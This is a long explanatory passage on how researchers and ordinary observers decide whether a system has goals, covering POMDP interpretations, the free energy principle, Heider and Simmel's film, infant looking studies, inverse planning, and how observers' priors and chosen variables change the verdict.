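The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Since the decision-maker doesn't know the hidden state, the best action depends on its belief b. The value V of a belief satisfies

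V(b) = the maximum over actions of [expected immediate reward + γ × expected V(b′)],

where b′ is the belief after the action and the next sensor value, updated by Bayes' rule. The action that achieves this maximum is optimal.

Biehl and Virgo consider machines whose output depends only on their internal state. Such a machine solves a POMDP if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state, taking into account the effects of the machine's actions, and if its output in every state is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The hidden states and rewards need not exist physically, and the machine never receives any reward.

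Biehl and Virgo use Dennett's idea differently from the Bayesian test. They assume that we already know how the machine works and ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with it, while Orseau and colleagues ask which description predicts the behaviour better.

### A dial that plans

Their example comes from a 1978 paper by the operations researcher Sondik. The world is in one of two hidden states and there are two actions. If we call the states "bad" and "good" and the actions "bold" and "cautious", the problem looks like this:

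| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the state is bad | −4 | 0 |
| Reward if the state is good | 4 | 3 |
| Chance that a bad state stays bad | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a good state turns bad | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of signal 1 if the new state is bad | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of signal 1 if the new state is good | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Biehl and Virgo print the first two rows with the opposite signs and call them rewards. But the action rule they give is optimal only if those numbers are costs, the term used in the title of Sondik's paper.

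The machine is a dial that can point to any number m from 0 to 1. We interpret m as the probability that the state is bad. The machine outputs "bold" if m is below 0.1188 and "cautious" otherwise. After each signal, a fixed formula moves the dial.

Suppose the dial is at 0.10, so the machine acts boldly. The chance that the next state is bad is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. If signal 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives (0.2 × 0.47) / (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.6 × 0.53) ≈ 0.23, and the machine's formula moves the dial to the same number. The machine now acts cautiously. If signal 2 follows, the dial falls to 0.11 and the machine acts boldly again.

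A decision-maker who cared only about the immediate reward would be bold whenever m was below 0.2. The optimal threshold is lower, partly because the cautious action makes the next state slightly less likely to be bad. Sondik had already proved that the rule is optimal, so the example shows that such machines exist. The machine contains only a dial, a threshold and the formulas that move the dial, with no list of rewards and no search through possible futures.

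Here too the definition is all-or-nothing. If a technician moved the threshold from 0.1188 to 0.15, the machine would lose very little reward, but it would no longer solve Sondik's problem. It might well solve a similar problem with slightly different rewards, and in that case the definition would count it as an agent with a different goal.

### The clockwork mouse again

Very simple machines can pass this test. The clockwork mouse with a sensor that steers it towards the smell of cheese needs two internal states, "smell on the left" and "smell on the right". In our POMDP, someone puts the cheese on a random side in each trial, the smell comes from the correct side 90 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for going to the side with the cheese. The state "smell on the right" then stands for a belief of 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. This belief is consistent, and going right is the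 optimal action. The mouse and this POMDP together are therefore an agent by Biehl and Virgo's definition.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test gives the opposite result, because this mouse does not adapt its policy when an experimenter rigs the floor. Rigging the floor does not change the result under Biehl and Virgo's definition, because we can say that the mouse has a false belief about where its movements take it. Biehl and Virgo also note that, unlike Kenton and colleagues, they do not consider the process that created the system.

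The clockwork fits another description equally well, that the mouse hates cheese and believes the smell usually comes from the empty side. This is the circularity Dennett described, in which an observer can attribute a different desire and still explain the same behavior by also changing the attributed belief. Opening the mouse does not remove the circularity, because the wheels inside are the same on both readings.

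Biehl and Virgo point out that the actions in an interpretation need not be real. A machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation as modelling its own influence on the world, although that influence exists only in the interpretation.

### Beliefs and goals attributed to behaviour

In two papers on the intentional stance, McGregor, timorl and Virgo apply a similar idea to a system's policy alone, without examining its internal states. The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment that can produce a success signal, which the system never sees. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy is more likely to succeed in that environment, the observer may treat the environment as the system's combined beliefs and goal.

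McGregor and colleagues show that every system fits such a description, because under the empty goal the environment never allows success and all policies do equally well. A description specifies the system's behaviour only if the system's policy is the single best one. By the theorem mentioned earlier, a policy can be the single best one if and only if it is deterministic.

Their proof uses a testing environment, which we can check on the small case of a system that always goes left. The environment gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step, but none after the first move to the right. A system that always goes left is therefore bound to succeed eventually. A system that chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin has a 1/4 chance of no success at each step, and half the time it then goes right and loses its chance for good. Its overall probability of failure F satisfies F = 1/8 + F/8,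 so F = 1/7. Any other departure from always going left also leaves some chance of failure, so always going left is the uniquely optimal policy.

### Updating as though one had failed

An observer who attributes beliefs to a system at one moment also needs to say how those beliefs change. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a description fits a system now, an updated version will fit it after the next step. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on what the system did and sensed, and also on the assumption that success has not happened yet, even if it has.

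Their example shows why. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step leads to success and then to environment X with probability 0.9, or to no success and environment Y with probability 0.1. The system can't tell which environment it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, which adds nothing towards the goal. In Y, only action B brings success. Choosing A gives a 0.9 chance of succeeding at least once, and choosing B makes success certain. The system should therefore act as though it were definitely in Y, even though ordinary updating makes X more probable, which seems to favour A.

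McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence. An observer can avoid it by attributing a slightly different environment, in which success can happen only once, so that ordinary Bayesian updating works. Even the rule by which a system seems to update its beliefs therefore depends on which description the observer chose.

Their result also shows that interpretation maps are constrained because a map must give a state the same belief every time the machine returns to it. This requirement ruled out the fair coin for the coin counter. It doesn't apply to behaviour alone, because the same behaviour can fit several descriptions at once, and the updated description is always one of them.

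The rule that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal can fail for systems with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a standard puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he turns off at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Among policies that don't use memory, this random policy is the only optimal one.

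After he passes the first exit, he should turn off at the next one, according to the updated description. A driver without memory could do that by always turning off, but ours still turns off only half the time. The description fits his journey as a whole, but its updated version doesn't fit the part after the first exit. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like these may explain why some descriptions of a system are more useful than others, but they say they have only begun to study the question.

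### The free energy principle

Researchers who work on the free energy principle make the more ambitious claim that if a statistical boundary separates a system from its surroundings, we can read its internal states as inferring what lies outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory, and most of its applications are in neuroscience, but McGregor and colleagues note that its proponents have also assigned mental states to nonliving physical systems.

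The theory divides the variables into four groups: external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. The sensory and active states form the boundary, or Markov blanket. In the long run, once we know the state of the boundary, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

p(η, s, a, μ) = p(η | s, a) × p(μ | s, a) × p(s, a).

Virgo and colleagues explain how to get beliefs from this in the simpler case without active states. For each sensory state, we take the average internal state and the average external state. To interpret an internal state, we find the sensory state for which it is the average and look up the matching external average. The belief is a bell curve centred on that value.

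A thermometer is a rough illustration, with the air outside, the glass as the boundary and the mercury inside. Suppose that when the glass is at 20 degrees, the mercury level averages 40 millimetres and the air temperature averages 21 degrees. A mercury level of 40 millimetres then represents the belief that the air is at about 21 degrees. On this theory, the internal states change in ways that reduce free energy, a quantity that is smaller the closer an approximate belief is to the exact Bayesian one.

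### Objections and revisions

The look-up works only if each internal state leads back to one sensory state. If the mercury had the same average level whether the glass was at 10 or 20 degrees, we couldn't say which air temperature it stood for. Aguilera and colleagues, among others, studied when the map exists for linear systems. Virgo and colleagues cite that paper and two others for problems in Friston's main 2019 account. Biehl co-wrote one of the other two, a technical critique, and Friston himself co-wrote the second.

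In his 2019 account, Friston assumed that the outside could influence the inside only through the boundary. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2021 revision but kept the statistical condition. Virgo and colleagues point out that, without the assumption, the outside may influence the inside directly.

Suppose, for example, that the outside is a coin that somebody flips at every step, and the inside copies the coin's previous result. At any moment the two are independent, because the coin has just been flipped again, so the statistical condition holds without any boundary variables. Yet the outside directly determines the next state of the inside. We therefore can't treat the boundary as the source of the machine's inputs, and unless we can, we can't check whether its beliefs follow from those inputs. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a boundary defined by influences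 over time might solve this problem.

They also object to the assumption that the whole system has settled into a stationary distribution, in which the long-run probabilities stay the same. It is hard to see how this applies to a growing animal. The theory seems to need the assumption because it takes the reasoner's model of the world from those probabilities. An interpretation map does not need it, since the observer supplies the model separately.

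Taking the model from the real environment also means that the system's model can't differ from the world it is in, which Biehl and Virgo consider a disadvantage. The counter fed with alternating heads and tails, for example, could not have a mistaken model of a coin. Biehl and Virgo mention that Parr, one of Friston's co-authors, has since allowed for a separate model in a comment on the paper by Aguilera and colleagues. This concedes the point, but the theory then no longer picks out a single belief for each internal state, which was one of its attractions. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this attraction and suggest that the model closest to the true environment might count as the best of the many consistent ones.

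The most important gap concerns updating. The light that showed only the last flip correlated with the coin, but the belief we assigned to it didn't change as Bayes' rule required. The free energy principle bases beliefs on correlations of this kind. Virgo and colleagues could identify a machine, a model and an interpretation map in the theory, but they did not know whether these satisfy any consistency equation, even an approximate one. Without such an equation, a suitable correlation would be enough to count as a belief, so many things would have beliefs simply because they correlate with their surroundings.

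The theory covers approximate inference, continuous time and noise, which the exact definitions leave out. Describing most real organisms would require all three. Virgo and colleagues think it might be possible to restate the theory with a consistency equation and without assuming a stationary distribution.

### A hierarchy of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* also examines a system's internal workings, but focuses on how the system transforms information rather than what its states mean. It sorts systems into three classes.

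A class I system reacts without memory. Its output is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, ε is random noise and α is a scaling factor that may drift over time but does not depend on the input. Someone who knew α could work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. The paper's examples include electrical resistors and Rube Goldberg machines, elaborate contraptions in which one event sets off the next.

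A class II system changes information irreversibly by a fixed rule T, so that R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). It may have internal states that store past inputs. One example is an electronic filter that smooths a signal. The paper also suggests blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

In a class III system, the system's own activity changes the rule itself. The paper proposes this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency. A river that deepens its own bed seems to meet this condition, because earlier floods change how the river responds to later rain.

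The condition conflicts with Biehl and Virgo's definition. Sondik's dial always follows the same formulas, so it appears to belong to class II. The hierarchy would then rule it out as an agent, although it updates its beliefs correctly and acts optimally on them. The smell-following mouse fails for the same reason. Here the hierarchy agrees with the causal test, which also requires a policy that can change. However, the hierarchy doesn't require the change to serve any goal.

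The boundaries between the classes are not clear enough to settle such conflicts. The paper places the classic on/off thermostat in class I but the "bang-bang" thermostat, another name for the same kind of device, in class II. Class II seems right by the paper's own definitions, because if the heater is on, we know that the room is below some temperature but can't work out the exact temperature.

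Whether a system belongs to class II or class III also depends on how we describe it. Suppose a device multiplies its input by a number w, and w grows a little each time the device is used. If we treat w as part of the rule, the rule changes and the device belongs to class III. If we treat w as an internal state, a fixed rule determines both the output and the next value of w, and the device belongs to class II. We can redescribe any system that changes its own rule in a regular way like this, including a neural network during training. So before applying the condition, we have to decide which of the system's properties count as its state and which as its rule.

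## How people attribute goals

People often decide that a system is trying to do something after watching it move for a few moments, without a list of candidate goals, an experiment or a view of its internal states. Psychologists have studied what leads them to do so, and the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues builds on this research. Human judgement seems an unreliable standard for checking a formal test, however, because people readily see goals even in pieces of cardboard.

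### A film about three shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures.

They asked the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened in the film. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of living beings, usually people, though two of them saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. All 33 reported that the triangles fight, that the large one tries to get out of the house, and that it later chases the other two. They also agreed that the shapes move the door, never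 the reverse.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of people. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle with words like aggressive, bad-tempered or domineering. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, and 33 thought the disc entered the house to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel tentatively traced these readings to details of the movement. For example, the large triangle seemed stronger because it hit more often and drove the small one back against the wall.

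A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, although their stories varied much more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the first group had neutral instructions. The third group's questionnaire included a question about what kind of person each shape was.

Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and too hard to understand. Orseau and colleagues gave much the same reason for describing AlphaGo's policy network by its goal. The film's cardboard shapes would fail the causal test, however. If someone had glued the door shut, the triangle would not have looked for another way out unless the people moving it had thought of one. Viewers who saw a chase correctly recognized what those people had staged, but they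 were wrong to attribute goals to the cardboard itself.

### Infants and needless detours

Adults may attribute goals because they have heard many stories about bullies and sweethearts, so psychologists have also tested infants. An infant who sees the same event repeatedly loses interest and looks away sooner, which is called habituation. If the infant then looks longer at a new event, the infant has at least noticed a difference.

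Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used this method with 12-month-olds. The infants watched an animated figure jump over an obstacle to reach a second figure. When they had lost interest, the experimenters removed the obstacle and showed them two new events. In one, the figure made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the second figure. The infants looked longer at the jump.

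The infants had already seen the figure jump, so if they remembered only how it moved, they should have looked longer at the new, straight path. The result makes sense if they expected the figure to take the most efficient route available. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely and colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds can judge whether a goal-directed action is rational.

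A simpler explanation may be that infants find jumps more interesting to watch, so experimenters need a control group that has seen the same jump with no obstacle to clear. *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) describes a long-running dispute about this kind of evidence, in which some researchers attribute longer looking to perceptual preferences instead of surprise.

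The experiment resembles a test by intervention, because removing the obstacle changes which movements are worth making. A figure that kept jumping afterwards would behave like the clockwork mouse that always goes right, and the infants apparently did not expect that. But a device with the rule "jump if something is in the way" would also go straight once the obstacle was gone. The infants' expectation therefore shows only that they didn't see the figure as a very simple device. It doesn't prove that they saw the figure as pursuing an outcome.

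Psychologists disagree about what makes infants look for a goal. Many believed that infants did so only when they saw something start moving by itself. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tested this belief in three habituation experiments. They concluded in *Goal attribution without agency cues* that infants begin with a principle and apply it wherever it works, without restricting it to people, animals or any other kind of object.

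*The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* contrasts a similarly broad view with a narrower one. On the narrower view, infants of six and nine months attribute goals only to very familiar actions such as grasping. On the broad view, they also attribute goals to an unfamiliar object if it reaches the same end in different ways and has a noticeable effect. Beier and Carey (2013) studied a different cue, whether one thing responds in turn to another. They think infants use one mechanism to detect an agent when they watch such an exchange and another when they take part in one.

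If infants rely on cues, they use something like a checklist and can decide that a thing is an agent before considering what it wants. Relying on a principle would instead require them to assume a goal and check whether it explains the movement, which is much closer to the Bayesian test.

People can explain a movement by its goal without referring to the mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates this with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The paper argues that infants start with explanations like the first, which mention only a goal, and later extend them to include mental states. Liu and Spelke (2016) write that five-year-olds already attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan for the best result, but that the origins of this ability remain an open question.

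### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the expectation of efficient action into a calculation. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run this in reverse, by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

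The sign ∝ means that we calculate the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scale the results to add up to 1. The last factor is the prior, and the factor before it comes from a model of a planner.

In Baker and colleagues' mazes, standing still or taking a horizontal or vertical step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2. The costs stop when the actor reaches its goal, so a perfect planner takes the shortest path. Baker and colleagues model an imperfect planner, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), as in the model behind MEG. The expected value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal.

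Suppose, for example, that an actor on the left of a maze may be heading for A in the top right corner or B in the bottom right corner. A wall stands in the way, with a gap in the middle. For someone going to A, the route over the top of the wall is one step shorter than the route through the gap. For someone going to B, it is three steps longer. To keep the sum short, we can treat the choice of route as a single action and set β to 1. The chance of going over the top is then

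- 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 if the goal is A;
- 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.05 if the goal is B.

If we see the actor go over the top, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94. If β were only 0.2, the chances of that route under A and B would be 0.55 and 0.35, and the probability of A would be 0.61, because a careless planner's route is weaker evidence of where it is going.

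If the wall had no gap, everyone would have to go over the top, and the probability of A would stay at one half. Going over the top is evidence about the goal only when the actor could have gone through a gap instead. Baker and colleagues found this pattern in people's judgements. When the wall was solid, people thought A and B about equally likely until the actor had passed it. When the actor ignored a gap, people thought B much less likely.

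### Which goals people consider

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues told 16 participants that they would see members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a different goal. The mazes were 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked by letters. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. The first assumes a single fixed goal and treats any detour as a mistake. The second lets the goal change after any action. The third allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal, such as a shop on the way home. The fourth is the rule of thumb that the actor is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

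The models give different probabilities when an actor seems to change its mind. Suppose the actor in our maze has gone over the top and then steps down towards B. Someone heading for A would take that step 5 per cent of the time, and someone heading for B would take it 90 per cent of the time. If the goal is fixed, the earlier evidence for A still counts in full, and the probability of B is only 0.54. If the actor had a one-in-four chance of picking a goal afresh before that step, the probability is 0.79. The rule of thumb, which leaves out the earlier route, gives 0.95. In the experiment, people quickly switched their guess to B after such a turn.

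The second experiment had 16 new participants, who saw a longer path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four journeys by the same alien. After each journey, they judged whether the alien would take a direct route from a new starting point or one that passed through a possible subgoal. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

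| Model | Goal judged along the way | Goal judged afterwards | Next route predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the third experiment, the fixed-goal model failed because it always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model and the rule of thumb could not predict new journeys until Baker and colleagues extended them. The extended versions treated a detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes. People tended instead to infer a subgoal, a place the traveller meant to pass through on the way to the final goal. They became more confident of a subgoal when the detour was longer, and when journeys from different starting points passed through the same place.

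The correlations are high, but in the first experiment the rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model. Most of the paths led fairly directly to one goal, so the latest move was enough to identify it. The two models' predictions differed mainly where the latest moves fitted both A and B but the earlier route did not. In such cases people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the actor had ignored the gap, while the rule of thumb predicted almost equal ratings. This is good evidence that people take the whole route into account, although it comes from a small part of the data. Averaging the ratings also hides any differences between participants.

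No single model was best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suspected that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen, so they calculated how well each model predicted the aliens' paths, without using anyone's ratings. In each experiment, the model that best predicted the paths also best matched people's judgements. In the third experiment, the subgoal model had a log-likelihood of −236.5, compared with −294.3 for the next best model.

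*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends the method to goals that concern someone else. It models how people can tell that one actor is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill or open a box. This brings inverse planning closer to Heider and Simmel's film, whose viewers mostly described what the shapes were doing to each other.

### Asking whether there is an agent at all

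Baker and colleagues assume in all four of their models that the actor is an agent. The participants assumed this too, because the instructions told them that the aliens were intelligent. They could rate one goal above another, but they couldn't use the rating scale to say that the thing on the screen had no goal.

Suppose a marble rolls down a sloping floor and through the gap in our wall. Someone heading for B takes that route with probability 0.95, and someone heading for A with probability 0.27, so inverse planning gives a probability of 0.78 that the marble's goal is B. The calculation can't conclude that the marble has no goal, because the probabilities of A and B have to add up to 1.

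The same assumption appears in recent work on machines that infer mental states. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer the beliefs, desires and destinations of simulated pedestrians, who choose among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. Their most fundamental assumption, they write, is that beliefs, desires and intentions generate the behaviour, or that it can at least be represented that way. Otherwise, they write, what the network tries to infer is not well defined.

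When Orseau and colleagues introduced their test, they noted that inverse planning can be used to infer a person's intentions, but not to decide whether to class a system as an agent or a device. Their test adds a device mixture as the alternative to an agent.

Baker and colleagues had already outlined a similar solution as work in progress. The upper level of their model would select one of three explanations for a movement: an intentional agent, an inanimate object, or a living thing without intentions. The lower level would find the best specific explanation of each kind, such as a particular goal. The third option could be useful for a jellyfish drifting and pulsing in a current, because a test with only two classes would have to classify it as either an agent or a device.

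An experiment on this question would test whether a goal-based model or a physics-based one better predicts when people see an intention. It would need animations in which the usual cues conflict, such as an object that starts moving by itself but takes a wasteful route, and another that needs a push but then goes around every obstacle. Baker and colleagues compared a rule of thumb with inverse planning only on the question of which goal an actor had. They mention that researchers have proposed similar rules to explain how people recognise intentional or living movement. Such a rule might still better explain why people see an actor in the first place.

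People also use information that a trajectory doesn't contain. Baker and colleagues expect judgements about whether something is an agent to depend on how it looks and how others describe it, as well as on what it does. Appearance can influence even infants. An observer might call a moving dot an agent after reading that it is an alien and a device after reading that it is a drop of oil, but a test that uses only the dot's movements must give the same result both times.

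### Human judgement as a standard

Orseau and colleagues deliberately modelled an artificial observer instead of human thinking. They wrote that it would be informative to find out how far their test agrees with human judgement, but left this for later work. An experimenter could show people the same six trajectories, with instructions as neutral as those for Heider and Simmel's first group, and then compare the test's odds with how readily people mention a goal.

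The wall-follower would be the most interesting case, because the test classifies it as a device with near certainty. If most people said that it wants to avoid walls, it would be unclear whether the test or their judgment was wrong.

There is a good argument for considering everyday judgements about agency, since the formal tests try to make an everyday concept precise. Researchers already check the tests against these judgements in clear cases. They would reject a test that classed falling stones as agents and foraging mice as devices, rather than change their minds about stones and mice.

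This argument doesn't extend to every case, since 33 of 34 people who watched Heider and Simmel's film described its cardboard shapes as living beings. Heider and Simmel wanted to know how these answers depended on the movements, and did not treat them as right or wrong. Baker and colleagues' correlations are the same sort of evidence. A correlation of 0.97 means that people reason as though actors were nearly rational, which could be true even if the actors were not.

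Baker and colleagues compare this possibility with intuitive physics, where people's ideas about moving objects can be simpler than the world is. Physicists don't change their laws of motion to fit those ideas. If being an agent were a fact about a system, like its mass, we would have just as little reason to change a formal test to fit people's judgments about what is an agent.

On Dennett's view, however, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. Human judgement then matters more, but it can still be mistaken, because a strategy can predict badly. An experimenter could ask people to predict what the wall-follower will do after someone moves a wall or a balloon, much as Baker and colleagues asked for predictions from a new starting point. If people who see a goal predict worse than those who see a simple rule, they are mistaken by Dennett's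 standard. If they predict better, the problem is probably that the test's list of goals contained only balloons.

Prediction won't settle every disagreement. If a dancer crosses the stage by a very inefficient route, we still call her movements intentional because the movements themselves are what she is trying to produce, and this judgement seems right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows its users to exclude goals of this kind, but a score calculated with that restriction could miss the dancer's purpose entirely.

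Doering and colleagues avoid relying on human opinion by using simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and desires they programmed. They point out that records of real behaviour don't include the beliefs and desires behind it, so a model meant to infer mental states might only have learned a pattern in the behaviour. Their solution suits programs whose goals someone wrote down in advance, but a mouse or a trained neural network has no such specification to check a test against.

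## How verdicts depend on the observer's choices

Two observers who test the same mouse and reach different verdicts can't look up which of them is right, because there is no record of what the mouse wants. They can still compare what they put into the test. Each observer has to choose a prior, a list of possible goals and a set of variables, because the mouse doesn't supply them. These choices make up the observer's frame, and some affect the verdict far more than others.

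### Priors and lists of goals

On the Bayesian test, ten straight steps to a goal gave odds of 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds, so the posterior probability that the system is an agent is 6.5/7.5, or about 0.87. An observer who expects only one system in ten to be an agent starts with odds of 1 to 9. The posterior odds are then 6.5/9, or about 0.72, which is a probability of about 0.42, so this observer thinks the system is probably a device.

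The two observers still agree about the evidence, since both multiplied their prior odds by 6.5. After a hundred straight steps, both would multiply their prior odds by 438 and reach posteriors of 0.998 and 0.98, so the choice between these two priors would hardly matter.

The list of goals can matter much more. Suppose an observer considers 4,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and only one of them fits the path. The agent mixture then gives the ten steps a probability of 1/4,000 × 1/11 = 1/44,000. The device mixture still gives them 1/286, so the odds in favour of the agent fall from 6.5 to 0.0065, or about 150 to 1 against. The system would have to take 153 straight steps before the odds favoured an agent again.

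A long list doesn't lower the odds by itself, because the odds depend on the share of the prior weight on goals that fit the path. If 1,000 of the 4,000 goals lay straight ahead, the odds would return to 6.5. An observer could also keep all 4,000 goals and give the right one a weight of a quarter, but would need a reason to do so before seeing the path. A biologist who has watched hundreds of mice has good reason to put a lot of weight on food, but someone facing an unfamiliar machine has no such experience.

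### Why a universal prior doesn't settle it

An observer could try to avoid these choices by basing each computer program's weight on its length. One advantage of this prior, Orseau and colleagues point out, is that the mixture soon predicts almost as well as any program that describes the system's behaviour, so the initial weights matter less and less.

That is true of predictions, but not of the comparison between agents and devices, because a device program can contain a planner that works for any goal. If the planner takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. In a programming language with a built-in planning command that takes one bit, the odds can never exceed 2 to 1. An observer who uses that language and starts from even odds will never give "agent" a probability above two thirds, however long the record is.

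The observer therefore still has to choose a language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

Penalising slow programs has the opposite effect, favouring the agent hypothesis. Suppose a program's weight halves each time its running time doubles. A device that plans ten moves ahead, with four options at each move, may have to check 4^10 = 2^20 sequences, which adds 20 bits to the penalty. The agent hypothesis receives no penalty for the same planning, and the observer has to decide how heavily to penalise goals to make up for this.

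### Which variables to include

The causal test doesn't need a prior, but Kenton and colleagues point out that its labels depend on which variables the observer chooses. If the model leaves out a variable the agent values, the test labels that variable's causes as utilities. If it leaves out a decision, the test labels the decision's effects as decisions.

The mouse on the icy floor shows how this happens. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Three experimenters differ in what, if anything, they leave out.

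| Variables in the model | Change | Response | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Cheese moves to the left | Chooses left instead of right | Choice is a decision, cheese is a utility |
| Choice, position | Floor usually reverses moves | Chooses left instead of right | Choice is a decision, position is a utility |
| Position, cheese | Cheese moves to the left | On the right in 25% of trials instead of 75% | Position is a decision, cheese is a utility |

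In the second model, the mouse starts choosing left because going left now usually takes it to the right-hand square, where the cheese still is. The experimenter has no variable for the cheese, so the mouse seems to want to be in that square for its own sake. In the third model, the rule for the mouse's position covers everything that determines where it ends up, including the choice the experimenter left out.

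Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with a thermometer. Its designer draws a blueprint, which determines how the thermometer turns out and so whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is labelled a decision and correctness a utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer is labelled a decision. If correctness is left out, the result suggests that the designer's aim was to produce a particular kind of thermometer. They consider all three results reasonable in context.

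It would be odd to conclude that the thermometer decides anything.

 

The labels make more sense if we read them loosely. A "decision" label means somebody made a decision at that variable or at one of its causes, and a "utility" label means somebody values that variable or one of its effects. On this reading, the three models of the mouse don't contradict each other.

Kenton and colleagues also advise experimenters to choose variables that they know how to measure and set. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. These rules exclude some bad models, but the experimenter still has to decide whether to include the cheese as a variable.

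Commenting on an Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey, who has worked with the paper's co-author Everitt on agents' incentives, raises a harder problem, which is that applying the test to a physical system requires knowing which of its parts count as a policy. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is one, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objective answers. Everitt agrees that the method relies on a division of the variables, and replies that a repeated game provides a natural one. But his reply assumes that the game's ordinary variables have already been identified, and someone starting from the neurons in a brain would still have to identify them.

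### Recording less detail

An observer who chooses the right variables can still record them too coarsely. Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese on 90 per cent of trials, whichever side the cheese is on. When the experimenter moves the cheese from right to left, the share of trials on which the mouse chooses right falls from 90 to 10 per cent. A second observer records only whether the mouse leaves the middle square. The mouse does so on every trial, before and after the cheese is moved, so this observer finds no adaptation and no decision.

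The other tests of behaviour fail in the same way. MEG, the score for how well a goal predicts behaviour, falls from 0.37 nats to 0 because only one possible action remains. On the Bayesian test, both hypotheses give that action a probability of 1, so the posterior always equals the prior.

The coarse record still shows some kinds of adaptation. If the experimenter took the cheese away and the mouse stopped moving, the second observer would notice.

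In the same online discussion, Kenton says one could coarse-grain the variables if the method takes too much computation. He says he has no results on this, but he expects that a system with at least one agent would still appear to have one, although the number of agents and the labels might change. He was thinking of using fewer variables, whereas the second observer merged two actions into one. Still, the mouse example shows that his expectation can't hold for every kind of coarse-graining, and the paper says only that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the test discovers an agent.

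Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a coarse description can't make an agent appear where there is none. The coarse model must reproduce the effects of interventions on the detailed one and distinguish all the situations that the action depends on. Then, if the detailed rules behind an action never respond to other rules, the coarse version of that action is not a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy changes with its circumstances.

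The condition about situations is necessary. Suppose a clockwork mouse always goes right when a lamp is green and left when it is blue. An observer who can't see colour records only that the lamp is on. If the experimenter changes the lamp from green on 90 per cent of trials to green on 10 per cent, this observer sees the mouse switch from usually going right to usually going left. The mouse seems to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same.

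### Goals that fit any behaviour

If all outcomes have the same utility k, every policy is optimal. For example, a mouse that goes right with probability r has an expected utility of rk + (1 − r)k = k, whatever r is.

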